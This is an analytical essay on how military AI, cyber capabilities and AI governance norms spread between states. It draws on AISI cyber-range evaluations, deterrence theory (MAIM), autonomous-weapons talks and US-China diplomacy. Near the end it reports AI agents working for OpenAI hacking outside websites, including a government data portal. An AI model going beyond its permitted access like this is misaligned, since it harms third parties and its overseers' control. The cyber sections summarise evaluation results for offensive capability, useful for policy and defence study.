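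Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. Companies everywhere have commercial reasons to copy it, and a finished program takes much less computing power to run than to train. If the military uses of AI stay close to the civilian ones, he expects the first country to adopt them to have only a brief advantage. That advantage would last longer if training became too expensive for most countries, or if the most important military uses had no civilian equivalent. His example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.

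He was writing about programs built for a single task. Both of his scenarios have partly come true with today's general-purpose models, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but anyone can download a good model a few months later.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology shifts the balance of power over decades, in favour of the country that spreads it through the most industries more than the country that has it first. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more by using machine tools throughout its manufacturing. Ding attributes this to a large supply of ordinary engineers, which he considers more important than a few brilliant inventors.

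Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that modern weapons are harder to copy because they are so complex that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of the people and companies that build them. Imperial Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleship within a few years, but China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the help of cyber espionage. Horowitz considers stealth uniquely hard to copy, and if he is right, the F-22 is a poor guide to how AI will spread.

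For AI, the three theories make different but compatible predictions. Horowitz's theory implies that cheap uses that leave an armed force's structure alone will spread quickly, while those that disrupt it will not. Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that a country can copy an AI model long before it can copy a submarine or an air-defence system that depends on the model. Ding's theory implies that the few years since ChatGPT's release are too short to show much change in national power.

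### Drones, chatbots and open models in military use

The war in Ukraine has tested the cheap end of this range. Both armies fly small drones made largely from commercial parts, and both jam the radio links that control them. To counter jamming, some drones use software to steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot marks a target, a camera and a small computer guide the drone to it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

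Neither side has kept such an advantage for long. In 2024, Russia began using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which no one can jam, and Ukraine was using its own by the following year. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself using a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia module. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but the account fits Horowitz's prediction for technology with a commercial basis. It does not contradict Gilli and Gilli, since a small drone is far less complex than a stealth fighter.

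The best AI models were developed in the United States, but the American military was still slow to give all its staff access to them. The US Air Force started an experimental chatbot in June 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon did not open GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to all of its roughly three million staff, until December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots that draft reports are also relatively easy to adopt because they don't threaten anyone's career.

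Horowitz describes the same contrast in older programmes. Project Maven, which uses image recognition to analyse drone video, met little resistance because it did not change how the services were structured. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, did not lead to an armed version. The navy instead bought a drone that refuels piloted aircraft.

Chinese military researchers have used whatever open models were good enough. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. A year later, Reuters found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. But tenders are only requests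 to buy, and a vehicle shown at a launch event may be years from service.

The evidence therefore supports Horowitz's distinction between access and adoption. An open-weight model reaches a foreign army's laboratories almost at once, but the army's units may not change how they fight because of it. Outsiders know little about whether such changes have happened in any of the large powers. The American use of Claude in operations in Iran suggests that adoption can be quick during a war.

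### Hacking as the fastest case

Breaking into computers requires no factory and little reorganisation, so both barriers to adoption in Horowitz's theory are low. Governments also have their best independent measurements in this field.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to exploit one weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could do this at expert level before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts a year later. The harder test is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Kimi K3 also attempted. The model starts with access to the network of about 20 machines and has to gain control of all of it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

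The table combines results from AISI's reports and from a test of Kimi K3 that AISI ran jointly with its American counterpart. Every attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Released or announced | Weights | Full attacks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
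| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | Closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, about a month after the model's announcement, the later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Anyone who knew only the April result would have underestimated the capability Anthropic had by May.

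These networks had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for an attacker, so successful attacks on them were little evidence of what models could do against well-protected organisations. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

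According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With GPT-6 Astra, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) can't show whether the models would get past a good security team. Nobody was watching for alarms, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main protections in Windows. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to reach by themselves, although they still had no passwords. But the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones,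 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a security-testing alliance with companies and rival AI laboratories (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Members could look for flaws in their own software before anyone else had a comparable tool.

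Foreign governments had to decide how far to believe Anthropic's claims about a model they couldn't buy. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they thought they needed independent verification. Britain got it because Anthropic gave the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access, and AISI could compare the model with earlier ones on tests it had run since 2023. Governments without such an institute depended on what AISI and Anthropic chose to publish.

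In Horowitz's terms, a restricted release temporarily turns a commercial technology into something like a military secret. The advantage goes to the developer's country and to the states and companies it trusts. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon the next good open-weight model is released.

### How much time defenders have

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models at four to seven months, and describes it as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

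Mythos Preview gave them about that long, or slightly less. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, 16 weeks later. Kimi K3 could also complete The Last Ones, but much less reliably than Mythos Preview. Its average progress was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which makes the lag about five months.

Defenders have to fit several jobs into this time:

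time exposed = time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it − open-weight lag

Suppose a company with early access needs two weeks to find a flaw in hospital software and six weeks to write and test a fix. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter may take another 13 weeks to install it. The total is 21 weeks, so a lag of 16 weeks leaves the hospital exposed for five. If the hospital installs the fix within a week, it is protected at least seven weeks before the lag ends. This explains why the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. The formula also somewhat understates the risk, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

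As with programming, a lag in months means a gap in the length of tasks models can do. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model that is four to seven months ahead can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the best open model can do. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they were the start of a faster trend.

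Attackers with a less reliable model than the leader's can compensate by attacking more networks. If Kimi K3 takes over a weakly protected network in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who tries ten such networks has a 65% chance of getting into at least one. That success rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten test runs. Attempts are also cheap. AISI calculated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

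Open models are already good enough for some tasks. The Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications with planted flaws, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models. However, the test measured how well the models worked inside A Security's own product, and small applications with planted flaws are easier targets than a hardened network. Open models still trail closed ones on harder work. In a test by the security firm Irregular, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,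 researchers say* (2026).

Attackers have begun to use these abilities outside the laboratory. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have also suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is unclear from these reports how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

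So many serious software flaws were disclosed in the same month that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But people can repair a flaw once it is disclosed, and he reads reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. If he is right, the most dangerous time will be the transition, while models find old flaws faster than people can fix them. Poorer countries and small organisations would be in danger longest, since they have the fewest people to install the fixes.

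The length of the warning also depends on what Chinese developers choose to release. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. In October, China's Commerce Ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

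If these changes last, they will give defenders everywhere more time before attackers can download comparable models, but they would not weaken the Chinese state. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such capabilities as strategic assets. A state that treats them this way may keep the strongest models for its own hackers, and tests of published models would then underestimate its capabilities.

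### What a short lead does to stability

A government that expects to be ahead for only six months has a reason to act within those six months. The temptation is strongest in hacking, because secret ways into a network lose their value as the other side's tools improve, whereas an army can keep a new tank in reserve. If the government's model finds a way into a rival's power grid, the rival's next model will probably find the same flaw and the rival will fix it.

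The rival faces the opposite temptation, which is to stop the leader before the lead turns into something worse. A simple calculation shows when sabotage looks worthwhile:

chance that the lead becomes decisive × chance that sabotage works × loss avoided > cost of sabotage

Suppose the rival values the loss at 100 and the harm to itself from attempting sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 5, and thinks an attack has a 50% chance of working. It gains on average from attacking if it believes there is more than a 10% chance that the lead will become decisive. This threshold falls as the loss grows, so a small suspicion is enough when national survival is at stake.

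Uncertainty about a rival's AI progress is dangerous. A navy can count a rival's carriers while they are under construction, but AI progress is much harder to see, so Horowitz expects countries to assume the worst. He sees a security dilemma whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states fear that a rival will gain a lead they can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, they have to race to keep up. Public test scores help only a little, because they leave out unreleased models.

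In the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether any lead in AI could be decisive between nuclear powers. James Fearon argues that it could not, because even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or build a perfect defence against them. He says the task is extremely complex, nobody could test the plan in advance, and the opponent can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the network. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

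Fearon's argument is persuasive about what a careful attacker could expect, because an attacker whose first strike misses a single submarine may lose several cities. It is less reassuring about the defender, because if leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller argues, a state that merely fears a disarming strike could attack first.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks, and each changes one part of the calculation above. Protecting data centres lowers the chance that sabotage works. In the example, if that chance fell from 50% to 10%, the rival would need to be at least 50% sure of a decisive lead before it attacked. However, a rival that sees protective walls going up has a reason to attack before they are finished, which the example doesn't account for. Threatening retaliation increases what the rival stands to lose, although this is difficult if the attacker can hide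 its identity. Reassurance, for example through openness or shared technology, makes the rival less suspicious.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this temptation to sabotage could become a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

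The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers every country if it loses control. Because rivals lose either way, they are likely to threaten or carry out sabotage before the project succeeds. Each state knows that the others would do this, which discourages it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

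Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and end with physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider such attacks feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is easy to block. They want states to agree on increasingly severe responses, specify what would trigger them, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look threatening, and let each other verify what they are doing. The clearest trigger they propose is a large group of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

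Hendrycks and Khoja summarise and answer objections from several critics. Two of them, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that sabotage would be as dependable a threat as nuclear retaliation, or that the victim would always know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so the victim doesn't need to know who did it. That is true of the sabotage itself, but a victim that blames the wrong country may still retaliate and start a conflict with a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

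Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised a more fundamental objection. A state that stops its project loses the project, and a state whose rival sabotages it also loses the project, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10. If sabotage works with probability r, then:

value of trying = (1 − r) × 100 − 10

Trying is better than stopping unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If the rival would follow successful sabotage with further measures that reduce the state's payoff by another 100, the threat deters whenever sabotage works more than 45% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument therefore depends heavily on the ladder of responses they propose, but that ladder also makes a wider war more likely if the threat fails.

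They also claim that MAIM would be useful even if deterrence were incomplete. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and it may avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignores every warning, other states at least learn that its intentions are hostile.

Rehman and colleagues also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warns of sudden, unforeseen advances. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, in which states would be tempted to attack with or without their proposal. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a description of how states might behave, but a weaker defence of it as a policy, because a government that announces in advance which kinds of research it will attack also has to act when its intelligence service reports such research by mistake.

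Diffusion weakens the threat of sabotage over time, because sabotage is easiest against a few enormous data centres. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a training run that needs 100,000 chips this year will need 10,000 next year, and many more places can hold 10,000 chips. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy a finished model, since the developer can keep a copy of the weights on a few hard drives elsewhere. MAIM might therefore delay a first dangerous breakthrough, but it is poorly suited to stopping others from repeating it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

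### How faster research would change the value of a lead

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so it is doubtful that either could dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be decisive once AI systems do AI research by themselves. They quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI can help make better AI.

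The size of this effect depends on how much automation speeds up research. Suppose the leader automates its research and then advances m times as fast as before, and the follower reaches the same point some months later and speeds up equally. When both have automated, the gap between them is:

gap in months of ordinary progress = lag in months × m

If research runs at twice the ordinary speed, a six-month lag amounts to a year of ordinary progress. At ten times the speed, it amounts to five years. The gap could be larger if research keeps accelerating or if the follower has fewer chips to run its automated researchers. It would be smaller if the follower could copy the results by distillation or theft.

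Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about how quickly such a process would reach superintelligence. David Abecassis suggests it could take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, the trigger Hendrycks and Khoja propose would come too late, and rivals would have to threaten sabotage at an earlier, less certain stage. In 2018, Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to secure its advantage before others could catch up.

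Pruet and colleagues illustrate how faster science could affect nuclear deterrence with a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. Navies plan submarines decades ahead and rely on them being hard to find. Before its first deployment, the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines would face detection technology that, at the ordinary pace, would have arrived well after the end of the submarine's intended lifetime.

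This is a scenario and not a forecast, and it concerns the science, which is only part of the work. Consider a ten-year weapons programme with four years of research and six of building, testing and training. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the programme takes:

4 / 10 + 6 = 6.4 years

Even if research were instant, a new submarine detector would still have to be built and taken to sea, and a rival can see some of the construction and change its plans in the meantime. A new hacking tool needs hardly any work after the research and can be ready within days. A six-month lead in automated research would therefore show up first in attacks on computer networks, where the rival may have the least warning and the most trouble telling who is responsible.

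## How rules and expectations spread between countries

Rules spread much more slowly than hacking tools. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on any. Meanwhile, armies have given their weapons more autonomy, and other armies have come to regard this as normal. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law, and it can permit conduct as well as forbid it.

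### The life cycle of a norm

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade governments one at a time. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which others adopt it mainly because they care about their reputation. In the last stage, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone questions it, as with women's right to vote in most of the world.

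The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Some 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France, which both produced landmines, may have helped to start the cascade when they came to support the ban, whereas a country that had never made or used landmines was not critical to it.

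Even a norm that looks settled can weaken. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

The United States and China are critical to almost any norm about frontier models because their companies build nearly all of them. Finnemore and Sikkink mostly studied campaigns, but an AI norm can also spread without one. Armies may repeat a practice until it seems normal, foreign sellers may have to follow a large market's laws to sell there, companies may copy each other's policies, or leaders may negotiate a deal.

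### Autonomous weapons in use and under negotiation

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A radio-controlled drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes all the targeting decisions. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

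Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that the way armies use autonomous weapons can create norms by itself. Weapons with considerable autonomy have been in service for decades. In automatic mode, the American Patriot air-defence system can identify incoming missiles and fire at them while its crew has only seconds to object. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, but armies kept buying the system. No treaty states that a few seconds of supervision are enough, yet armies that rely on these systems have trained and planned as if they were. The use of self-steering drones in Ukraine may be creating similar norms for attacks on vehicles and people.

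Governments have also signed several non-binding statements about military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise to check that new weapons are legal, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the same year, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

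| Text | Year | States in support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | 2023 | about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul | 2024 | about 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña | 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Support for the REAIM texts has fallen, the opposite of a cascade. But the texts differ and the United States changed presidents between them, so the decline doesn't show that governments have become less worried about military AI. China still supports international rules in principle. In November 2026 its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

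The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks could produce binding rules, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

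The members held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they weakened the text in the last two days. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the majority proposed negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and to "negotiate". By half past three, the members had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

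A group of government experts now has two years to write this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month earlier.

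Those 163 states are 84% of the UN's members. The 100 or so that wanted binding rules are about half, well above the one-third tipping point, but support has not spread to the opponents. Several of the opponents are major arms producers, which makes them critical, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. Supporters of a landmine ban met the same obstacle in the CCW in 1996 and went on to negotiate their treaty outside it. Løvold wants supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to do the same.

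### How permission spreads

A norm that permits something can start without a treaty, when one influential state acts and gives a legal reason that others then cite. This happened with drone strikes. In 2016, the US State Department's legal adviser set out factors for deciding when a state may strike in self-defence before an attack on it has begun. The factors, which a former British government lawyer had proposed in 2012, don't require the state to know exactly where the attack would take place. Britain had killed one of its own citizens with a drone in Syria in 2015, and its attorney general adopted the same factors in a speech in January 2017. Australia's attorney-general endorsed the British position three months later.

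AI companies have also loosened their rules with foreign competitors in mind. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use its Llama models, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons and referred to a global competition for leadership in AI.

A statement meant as a restriction can permit whatever it leaves out. For example, the Political Declaration doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a government that endorses it can build weapons that attack without such approval and truthfully say it is keeping its promises.

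### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union can influence foreign companies without any other government's consent because it sets the conditions for selling to about 450 million people. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the resulting spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply a European rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, or foreign parliaments may pass similar laws.

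The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Developers that offer such models in the EU must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would be just above that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

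Bradford's argument about companies comes down to a comparison. One worldwide version makes sense if:

cost of keeping two versions > extra cost of following the European rule elsewhere

If a European rule requires tests that cost $5 million, and training a separate model for Europe would cost $100 million, a company will train one model, test it once and sell it everywhere. But if the rule concerns a feature that the company can switch off for European users, a second version costs almost nothing and the rule affects only Europe. Meta did something similar with Llama 3.2, whose licence did not allow companies based in the EU to use the versions that can read images. Meta's main concern at the time was European data-protection law rather than the AI Act.

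The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for rules about building and testing a model, and weak for rules about what it offers users. The evidence for this is thin so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published safety tests for their models before the Act required any, so it's hard to credit the EU for the tests they publish now.

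The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no large Chinese developers. The Act covers Chinese models offered in the EU, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe would lose less if it were excluded from that market. European companies can also keep using copies they have already downloaded.

Parliaments outside the EU have borrowed some ideas from the EU's AI Act, usually with weaker penalties. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties on "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk category, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the Act would spread through both companies and parliaments. Their study came out before ChatGPT,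 and so before most of the debate about general-purpose models. Other countries have adopted the EU's terms for these models more widely than its obligations.

### From company policies to law

Much of the safety content of the EU's code of practice began as company policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards before it went further with a model that had reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had promoted the idea, and companies could build on one another's policies.

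At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured promises from 16 companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original 16.

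The deadline had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025. Concern about dangerous AI can't explain that timing, because it had been growing for years. But not every company kept the promise. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, although 20 had signed the commitments by then. Z.ai was not among the 12.

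Legislators have since made such frameworks compulsory for some developers. Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code must write a framework and send it to the Commission. California's SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The idea has also reached China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry association, though these are less specific about when a company would have to stop.

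Part of what looks like the EU's influence on AI rules elsewhere, or the "Brussels effect", began with developers in San Francisco. The EU and California rules met relatively little resistance because many developers were already doing roughly what they required. The disadvantage is that both sets of rules leave developers a lot of freedom to decide which risks are too high. A company can comply with an undemanding framework or rewrite a demanding one, and some laboratories have already weakened their pledges to pause.

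### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In mid-2026, it emerged that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into outside websites while working for OpenAI. One target was an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a communication channel for AI incidents. This timing alone does not show that the hacks brought the two governments together.

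The agreement to hold the dialogue predates the hacks. President Trump and President Xi agreed to it during Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 21 July, officials were planning talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that the first session took place in New York as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

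The hacks may have had more to do with the communication channel. Xinhua's report in May mentioned only a dialogue, and American officials announced the plan for a channel shortly before the leaders met in September, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments' short announcements don't mention the hacks, and rival powers have set up hotlines for other dangers since the Cuban missile crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a different reason for the American interest in talks, telling AFP that Trump feels freer to approve them because he is confident that the United States is ahead. The hacks probably made the channel seem more urgent, but they did not cause the talks.

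The official U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are very short and almost identical. According to both, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up the channel, but the announcements use different names for the technology. The White House text calls it "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's English text still calls it AI.

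Neither passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it means a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises the harder problem that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese computers, it is unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. A government that receives a message about such a break-in can't easily tell whether it is an honest warning or a cover story.

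China has not accepted its AI dialogue with the United States as the basis for global rules. On 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the dialogue looked more like the American approach, limited to safety and warnings, than the broad ethical rules China had favoured. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

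Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but nobody has explained what these would be or when negotiations would start.

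Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In Xinhua's account, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control but did not mention armed forces, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

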